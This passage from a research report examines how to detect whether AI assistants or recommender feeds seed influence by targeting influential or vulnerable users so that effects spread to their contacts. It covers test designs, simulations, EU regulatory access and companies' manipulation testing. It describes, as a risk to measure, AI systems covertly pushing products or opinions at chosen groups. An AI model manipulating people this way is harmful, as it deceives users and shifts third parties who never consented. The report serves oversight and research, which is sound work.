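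A test for seeding would instead vary how influential or vulnerable the test users appear. This is fairly easy with an assistant. One test user could mention running a youth club with 300 members and another a hobby that involves nobody else, before both ask the same question about a political issue or a product. On a feed, researchers would need accounts with many real-looking followers, which are harder to create and may break the platform's rules.

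The test is small compared with a community trial. If an assistant promoted something in 10% of conversations with ordinary users and 15% of those with influential ones, about 700 conversations of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The conversations should cover many scenarios, because repeating one prompt 700 times shows only how the assistant handles that prompt.

Records of real users show unequal treatment, but not what causes it. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 asked users at high psychological risk fewer follow-up questions when they described distress, and gave users who felt a strong bond with it more warmth and less advice when they asked for help. On the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, what users talked about affected the replies more than who the users were. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that ChatGPT steered conversations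 more when users saw it as a companion. In both studies, the replies may have differed because users wrote different things, a possibility that matched accounts rule out.

Different treatment can also be appropriate. A youth worker may need different information than someone with no responsibility for children, and a distressed user may need more care. Different treatment is worrying when the system pushes a product or opinion harder at one group and nothing in the request calls for it.

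A test that finds no difference between accounts covers only the traits that researchers varied. If they varied only stated loneliness or follower counts, they would miss a cue like the favourite colour in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. Test accounts also have no real friends, so even a clear difference does not show that the extra attention affects anyone else.

### How far could the platform move people?

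The tests above measure what a system does now. Performative power measures how far a firm could move people by changing its algorithm. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define it as

P = max over f of (1/n) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here n is the number of people and the sum runs over each person u. The behaviour being measured, such as hours spent watching a certain kind of video, is z(u) under the current algorithm and z_f(u) under an alternative f. The function dist measures how far apart the two are, and E is the expected value. P is therefore the largest average change in behaviour that any available algorithm would cause.

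P is defined as the largest effect, so the measured effect of any single change gives a lower limit on P. Shifts in opposite directions don't cancel out, because P is based on distances. If an algorithm moved half the population ten points to the left and half ten points to the right, the average opinion would stay the same, but P would be at least 10. In a theoretical model, Hardt and colleagues found that personalisation increases a firm's performative power and competition reduces it.

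*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) shows how to measure a search engine's effect on clicks from outside the company. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and it recorded about 57,000 searches over five months. Google's top result lost 42% of its clicks when the extension moved it down one place, and more than half when it moved it down two. Where Google itself showed adverts or shopping boxes, these and the demotion together reduced clicks by 66%.

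This experiment measured a direct effect, because the extension changed results only for its own users. It also measured clicks, which are much easier to move than opinions. But the definition can also cover spillover. A platform could restrict f to changes in how it treats 1% of its users, and average the distance over the other 99%. The result would be the largest average shift it could cause in untargeted people by treating the 1% differently. Measuring this would still require a community trial, with the sample sizes given above.

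Measuring performative power helps to decide which platforms to investigate, since a platform that cannot influence its own users has little chance of influencing their friends. High performative power does not show that a company is using it.

### What simulated populations can contribute

A simulation can model the whole chain of influence, from the system to the seeds and on to their contacts, and record every step. Researchers increasingly fill such simulations with language-model agents that play people with different ages, personalities and views. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes simulated societies in which researchers have studied polarisation and the spread of inflammatory messages. Researchers can also rerun the same simulated population many times, seeding it differently each time, which is impossible with a real town.

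The agents predict average responses to a message well. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews attempts to validate them, including a study of 70 survey experiments. In that study, the effects GPT-4 predicted correlated at about 0.85 to 0.94 with the effects on people. This supports using models to estimate which messages have larger direct effects, but survey experiments do not test whether people pass anything on.

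Evidence on groups is weaker. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared agents with people in an experiment on cooperation in networks. The agents matched the group's overall behaviour but not the behaviour of individuals. A simulation can therefore produce realistic overall behaviour for the wrong reasons, and may then misidentify the best seeds.

Agents also differ from one another much less than people do. In *From Blueprint to Reality* (2026), their responses varied one-twentieth as much as those of real populations. Suppose people's willingness to adopt follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and only those above 70 adopt before any of their friends. About 2.3% of people would adopt that early. With one-twentieth of the variability, practically no agents would, so a cascade that starts easily among people might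 never start in the simulation. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) concludes that studies of unusual people or of differences between people should include human participants.

The choice of model can also determine the result, as it did in the naming experiment with AI agents. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for robustness audits of such simulations. At a minimum, researchers should check that a finding holds when they change the model, prompt and network.

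The survey recommends using such simulations to generate hypotheses and run tests before a field experiment, not to replace one. Researchers can also use them to check a trial's design by building a known multiplier into a simulated population, adding leaks and missing links, and seeing whether their analysis recovers the multiplier. This check works even if the simulated agents are unrealistic. But a large cascade among simulated people is not, by itself, evidence that a deployed system is shifting real ones.

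### A sequence of measurements

The easiest tests should come first. Outsiders can carry out step 1 and parts of step 2, while the others mostly need the company's cooperation. Testing should continue even if step 1 finds nothing, because a system can seed a population through a trait that nobody thought to test.

1. Compare matched accounts that differ only in apparent influence or vulnerability. It would be alarming if the system pushed the same product or opinion clearly more often at one kind of user, across many scenarios, when nothing in the request explained it.
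2. Measure the direct effect with an A/B test, separately for groups that researchers have ranked in advance by influence and vulnerability. An effect of ten points on a subject the users had not raised would be alarming, since it would be about ten times the covert effect that Velez and colleagues found. So would a large effect on a small group behind an average near zero.
3. Run an A/B test and a community trial of the same system side by side. The warning sign is a clearly larger effect in the community trial, because it would mean that people are passing the change on.
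4. Run a two-stage trial in which the system targets 1% of people or fewer, and compare its own choice of seeds with random ones. In a trial of the size calculated above, any detectable spillover would be alarming, because it would imply a cascade near its tipping point. A single community that shifted by tens of points would also justify an immediate repeat.
5. Leave the top 1% of users out of the targeting in some communities. If this removed 30% of the overall effect, those users would matter 30 times as much as their number suggests, and a few accounts would be enough to cause or prevent much of the change.
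6. Stop the targeting and keep following the holdout communities. The most serious result would be a gap that continued to grow for months, because switching the system off would then no longer stop the shift.

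## Who could make these measurements, and what access would they need?

Only the company that runs a system can carry out most of these experiments on the deployed product, because nobody else can switch off its targeting in randomly chosen communities. But the company has little data on people who don't use the system. In the EU, regulators, auditors and researchers can obtain much of what the largest services already record. Researchers have no right to make a company run a new trial, but they can run smaller trials with their own system.

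### The records that matter

The table lists the records an investigation would need and who could get them from a service subject to the strictest tier of EU rules. Vetted researchers are those a national regulator has approved to access a company's data.

| Record | What it shows | Company | Regulators and auditors | Vetted researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure logs | What each user saw or heard from the system, and when | Has them | Can obtain them | Can request them |
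| Contact graph | Who could have influenced whom | Has links on its own service, or only fragments if it runs an assistant | Can obtain what the company has | Can request what the company has |
| Dated changes to ranking and hidden instructions | When the system began to treat people differently | Has them | Can obtain them | Can request them |
| Memory and personalisation settings | What the system could use to tell users apart | Has them | Can obtain them | Can request them |
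| Outcomes for people who do not use the system | Whether a change reached them | Mostly lacks them | Mostly lack them | Can collect them through surveys or public records |

A company can run every test in the previous section, but needs outside data for the last row. It could pay for a survey, or use public records as Facebook did in its voting experiment. When a shop builds a chatbot on another company's model, the model's provider may have only the conversations, and not the shop's records of what customers bought.

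### What EU regulators and auditors can demand

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has special rules for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission had designated 28 such services by the end of August 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. The text of the Act from the Council of the European Union gives them these duties:

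- **Article 34:** They must assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include negative effects on elections, public debate, public health and mental well-being. The assessment must consider recommenders, advertising and deliberate manipulation of the service.
- **Article 35:** They must reduce the risks they identify, for example by testing and changing their algorithms.
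- **Article 37:** They must pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises.
- **Article 40:** They must give regulators the data needed to check compliance, and explain how their algorithms work and how they test them.

These duties are broad enough to cover spillover, but none requires a company to measure it. An auditor checks whether the company has met its legal obligations, so a company could in principle pass without comparing targeted and untargeted communities. The published version of an audit can also leave out confidential material, so a company may have measured spillover even if the published report doesn't mention it.

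Griffin (2025), in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*, criticises the Act for asking companies to protect vaguely defined and contestable values. This vagueness lets each company decide for itself what counts as enough evidence about its effect on public debate. A company may also prefer not to look hard for risks, since finding one creates a duty to reduce it.

### What researchers can request

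Article 40 also opens company data to outside researchers who study systemic risks in the EU. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure.

1. Researchers apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and promise to publish their results free of charge.
2. The regulator in the country where the company is established has 80 working days, or about four months, to decide whether to send the company a request. It can extend this deadline if it gives reasons.
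3. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and commercial considerations alone do not justify an automatic refusal.
4. The regulator decides how the researchers get access. It can require them to work in a secure environment that the data never leave.

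The regulation's examples of data that researchers can request include relationship networks, each user's exposure to content, data used for personalisation and the results of A/B tests. The examples do not include an assistant's hidden instructions or stored memories, but the list is not exhaustive.

Together, these data could let researchers measure spillover without a new experiment. If a platform once tested a new ranking on a random 1% of its users, researchers could apply exposure mapping to the old test. They would need each user's assignment and later behaviour, not just a summary of the results.

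This right covers only existing data. If a company has never run a community trial, researchers cannot use Article 40 to make it run one. They also cannot get outcomes from the company for people it has no data on, though they may combine its records with other sources.

A second route is open to researchers outside universities, including those at non-profit organisations. It covers only data publicly accessible on the service, such as posts and follower counts. These data could help with an audit of a feed, but they would miss most of what an assistant does, which happens in private conversations.

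### ChatGPT is covered, but perhaps only in part

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Hajdari (2026) describes this as a first for an AI chatbot (*EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so its first risk assessment under the Act may not yet exist.

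The designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function. According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), it is unclear how far the rules apply to conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging, which suggests a narrow reading. But Article 34 also covers a service's "related systems", and the chat function could count as one. This matters for seeding because someone who asks for advice about a friend or a political argument may never trigger a search.

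Vermeulen and Lemoine also note that OpenAI will have to publish a repository of the adverts in ChatGPT. Under the Act, it must state which groups an advertiser targeted and how many people each advert reached. Outsiders could therefore see whether an advertiser had targeted a particular group, but not what happened to the friends of people in that group.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation, is already using the vetted route to investigate whether the AI summaries in Google's search results take readers away from news sites.

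### The EU's rules on manipulation

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies to AI systems however many users they have. Article 5 bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting people's weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

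The ban could apply to a seeded cascade, because the harm can fall on someone other than the person the system manipulated. It would not apply to a cascade that began with open and accurate arguments, however far it spread. A regulator would need evidence of harm to enforce the ban, but the ban doesn't require anyone to measure spillover.

A code of practice helps developers of the most capable models comply with other parts of the AI Act. Developers who sign it must assess harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. The code's definition of harmful manipulation includes targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, so it covers both the mass route and a form of seeding.

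### What AI companies test for

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks, in April 2025. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, investigations of misuse and limits on political campaigning. Critics included Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who called the change a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive (Fortune, 2025). A safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision, partly because manipulation is hard to test before release.

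OpenAI has since returned to manipulation in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is its public summary under the EU code. The framework lists influence operations and election interference among the risks. But OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and does not yet estimate how likely or severe the harm would be, though it does so for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It also sets no levels of manipulative ability that would trigger extra precautions, and argues that monitoring after release is more useful than testing beforehand.

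That argument has some force, because nobody can observe a cascade before people use the product. However, the monitoring tools OpenAI describes look for incidents and misuse. They might catch a propagandist who uses ChatGPT to write posts, but they would not reveal a gradual change among people who have never used it.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does set a threshold, which is also exploratory. A model reaches this threshold if it can substantially and systematically change beliefs and behaviour "over the course of interactions with the model", in ways likely to cause severe harm. This definition concerns the people who talk to the model.

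In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) describes nine Google studies with over 10,000 participants, which measured whether a model could change their investment decisions or their choice of dietary supplements. King cautions that behaviour in the laboratory may not predict behaviour elsewhere. Google plans to extend the work to audio, video and AI agents, but does not mention extending it to participants' friends or families.

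Developers elsewhere also test for manipulation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, assesses it as one of five main risks. But neither OpenAI's framework nor Google's includes a test of whether a model's influence passes from its users to other people.

### Contacts who never agreed to take part

To measure spillover, researchers have to study people the system did not target, most of whom will not have agreed to be studied. If 1,000 users shared contact lists with 200 names each, the researchers could have data on up to 200,000 other people.

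EU law does not always require the contacts' consent. Under the 2025 regulation, vetted researchers can instead rely on the public interest or on legitimate interests, with further conditions for sensitive data such as political opinions. They must also show that they have assessed the privacy risks. This makes the research possible, but some contacts would surely object if they knew about it.

A community trial avoids much of the problem because it needs no contact lists. Researchers can use totals for each community, such as sales by postcode, and subtract the purchases of the targeted people, who can consent. They would learn whether untargeted people had changed, which is the main question, though not who influenced whom.

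### Spreading something to see whether it spreads

A successful seeding experiment changes people who never agreed to take part. Google debriefed the participants in its manipulation studies, but researchers cannot debrief a friend of a friend whom they cannot identify. If the reproduction number is above 1, the behaviour could also keep spreading after the experiment ends.

One reply is to seed something beneficial, as the trials with vitamins and fortified salt did. But a useful habit may spread differently from a political belief or a false rumour, so the result might not apply to the cases that cause most concern.

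A better option is to remove influence instead of adding it, by switching off the targeting in some "holdout" communities. This exposes nobody to anything new and tests the actual system on the subjects it already affects. If the targeting turns out to be useful, the holdout communities will have gone without it for a while, but companies routinely delay features in this way. Only the company can run such a test, which raises the problem of control.

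### Who controls a joint study

Companies and academics can run experiments together, as Meta and academics did on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, but people may distrust the results. Meta's staff handled the raw data, while the academics had the final say over the papers' content. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged in *Independence by permission* (2023) that the research was trustworthy but the arrangement was not a model for future work, because the academics' independence depended on Meta.

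A later dispute concerned the experiment that replaced algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, which reduced untrustworthy news in the standard feed. The control group had therefore used an unusual version of the algorithm.

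Random assignment still made the comparison valid for the feed Meta was running at the time. But readers could easily mistake the result for evidence about Facebook's normal algorithm, which the experiment did not test. A dated list of ranking changes, published with the results, would have made this clear. A trial of an assistant would need a similar list of changes to the model and its hidden instructions.

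Outsiders can also work inside a company under rules agreed in advance. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which four organisations, including the evaluation group METR, work on site in a secure environment. The rules cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These assessors examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring, but the same arrangement could give outsiders access to a spillover trial.

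### Running a trial without the company

Researchers can avoid depending on a company by building their own system, as Velez and colleagues did for their eight-week experiment. This is easier with an assistant than with a social media feed, because an assistant is useful to one person even if none of their friends join. The researchers can survey that person's neighbours separately.

Such a trial could be smaller than the previous section's example suggests. If 100 of 200 communities had ten seeds each, only 1,000 people would need to use the assistant. If researchers surveyed 100 untargeted people in every community, or 20,000 in total, the smallest detectable spillover would be about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 1.7 if they had data on everyone. A well-funded project could run this trial, since each of Banerjee and colleagues' trials in India covered more than 200 communities.

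However, even with the 21-point direct effect of an open conversation, the multiplier would have to be about 10 for the trial to detect it, compared with about 8 in the previous section's example.

An independent trial would also test the researchers' own choice of seeds and instructions. The researchers could build their assistant on a commercial model, which would show what that model can do to a community when somebody directs it. They would still need a company's records or cooperation to find out whether its product already singles people out and whether those people's contacts change as a result.
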